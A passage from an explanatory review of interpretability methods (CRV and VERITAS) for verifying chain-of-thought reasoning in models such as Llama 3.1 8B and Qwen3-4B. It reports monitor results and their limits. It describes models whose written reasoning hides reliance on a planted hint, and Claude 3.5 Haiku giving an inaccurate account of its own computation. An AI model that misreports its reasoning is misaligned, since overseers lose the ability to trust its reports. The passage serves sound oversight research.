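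The third approach looks inside the model. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, developed a method at Meta called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They replace one component in each layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute that does nearly the same calculation with a small number of active features. People can interpret some of these features, such as one associated with multiplication.
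2. For each step of a chain, they trace which input words and features most influenced the model's output. The result is an attribution graph.
3. They summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely they connect.
4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The arrows in an attribution graph estimate influence within the model's computation, whereas those in a premise graph show support that a reader infers from the text. But the estimates apply to a version of the model with transcoders in it, which only approximates the original.

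A program labelled the steps for true-or-false expressions and arithmetic. A larger Llama model labelled the steps for GSM8K, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of its labels. The main score, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50 percent. The last column shows how many correct steps CRV flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the mistakes.

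| Dataset | CRV, AUROC (%) | Best other method, AUROC (%) | Correct steps CRV flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79.2 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37.1 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 79.6 |

The graphs clearly contain information about mistakes, and CRV beat the other methods on all three datasets. Those methods used the model's output probabilities or its activations, so the table doesn't compare CRV with a verifier that reads the step. On GSM8K, CRV would have to flag four out of five correct steps to catch nearly all the mistakes. Zhao and colleagues don't propose CRV as a practical verifier, since it needs too much computation.

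The signs of a mistake also differ from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 percent on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.8 percent on true-or-false expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three datasets restored most of the lost performance. In arithmetic, the graph's shape mattered less than how active and influential its features were. Leaving out the measures of shape raised the share of correct steps flagged as mistakes from 37 to 39 percent, while leaving out the measures of activity raised it to 49 percent.

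Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to repair mistakes. In one chain, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early and wrote 7 × 14 = 98. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers returned to that point and held the feature at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected a mistake by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

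These interventions on the computation show that the features affected what the model wrote. They are weaker evidence that the general signs of error CRV detects cause mistakes. Turning off a multiplication feature would probably make a model less likely to multiply whether or not multiplying was a mistake, and two repaired examples are too few to show how often such repairs work.

CRV also doesn't test faithfulness, even though it examines the model's internals. Its classifier is trained on labels for correct and incorrect steps, so it should flag 4 × 3 = 14 even if the model uses the 14 in later steps, and pass correct arithmetic even if the model recalled the answer instead of calculating it. A perfect detector of mistakes would also accept Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59, because the steps in that account are correct arithmetic. Detecting the inaccuracy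 would require comparing the account with what the model computed, which CRV's classifier doesn't do.

### Trying to match the text to the computation

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector, VERITAS, on labels for faithfulness. VERITAS uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an internal state makes a model more likely to write later. The lens describes the states in every layer with the same vocabulary.

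VERITAS works as follows:

1. The researchers feed a question and a finished chain to Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-4B and record the model's internal states at the ends of sentences and clauses.
2. They compare faithful and unfaithful chains for the same questions, and find the words most strongly associated with the states in faithful chains. They call these words anchors.
3. For a new chain, they measure how closely the states align with the anchors, in which layers and parts of the chain this happens, and how it changes along the way.
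4. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the chain faithful or unfaithful.

The labels come from two benchmarks. FaithCoT-Bench provides the experts' judgements on its four sets of questions. BonaFide's questions include a misleading hint, and Wang and colleagues kept only chains whose answers followed it. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. Of the 1,016 chains, 87.5 percent were unfaithful.

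The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains) as a percentage. Guessing would score 50. "Best other" is the highest score among seven alternatives, including a prompted judge and simpler classifiers trained on activations.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B: VERITAS | Qwen3-4B: best other | Llama 3.1 8B: VERITAS | Llama 3.1 8B: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
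| BonaFide (hint test) | 85.2 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 78.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 76.5 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 67.7 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 71.9 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 62.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.8 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 70.9 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 64.1 | 55.2 | 62.1 | 55.8 |

VERITAS had the highest score on every dataset with both models, though sometimes by a small margin. It led the prompted judge by about 20 points on average, but the judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A capable reader could usually tell from the text whether a chain acknowledges a hint, so a stronger judge might close much of that gap on BonaFide.

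The detector carried over fairly well between FaithCoT-Bench's four datasets. Without retraining, it kept 88 to 90 percent of its balanced accuracy. Guessing would keep about 70 percent, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

It is less clear what VERITAS detects. The FaithCoT-Bench labels record how readers judged the text, so a classifier trained on them may learn which internal states go with reasoning that looks bad. BonaFide's labels have a firmer basis because the answers followed a planted hint, but they also depend on what the text mentions. On that benchmark, the most informative anchors included "text", "provided" and "statement". A model's internal states might well reflect such words when it processes a chain that discusses the hint, so the classifier could be detecting that the chain mentions the hint.

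A bigger problem is that the internal states mostly come from a model that did not write the chain. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues took the states from Llama or Qwen3-4B as it read them. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the FaithCoT-Bench chains, yet VERITAS averaged 72 percent on them with Qwen's states and 70 percent with Llama's. This suggests that much of the signal is in the text and available to any model that reads it.

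As tested, VERITAS therefore can't distinguish between the two models that saw "Answer key: 3" and wrote the same four steps. If Llama reads both chains, the identical text produces identical internal states, so VERITAS gives both the same verdict. Examining a model's internal states helps here only if that model wrote the chain.

In one analysis, Wang and colleagues compare text with computation by projecting the words of the chain and the internal states onto the same scale. They find that the two follow more similar paths in faithful chains, particularly near the end. But their detector measures only the internal states. They also cite a method by Shen, Tan and colleagues that comes closer to matching text and computation directly, because it compares a reasoning graph traced from a model's circuits with one built from the text.

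Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems would be a good test for either method. Their experiments used activation patching to show whether the answer depended on the content of a particular step. A detector could predict the patching result from the same model's states before the patch, and no one would have to judge faithfulness from the text.
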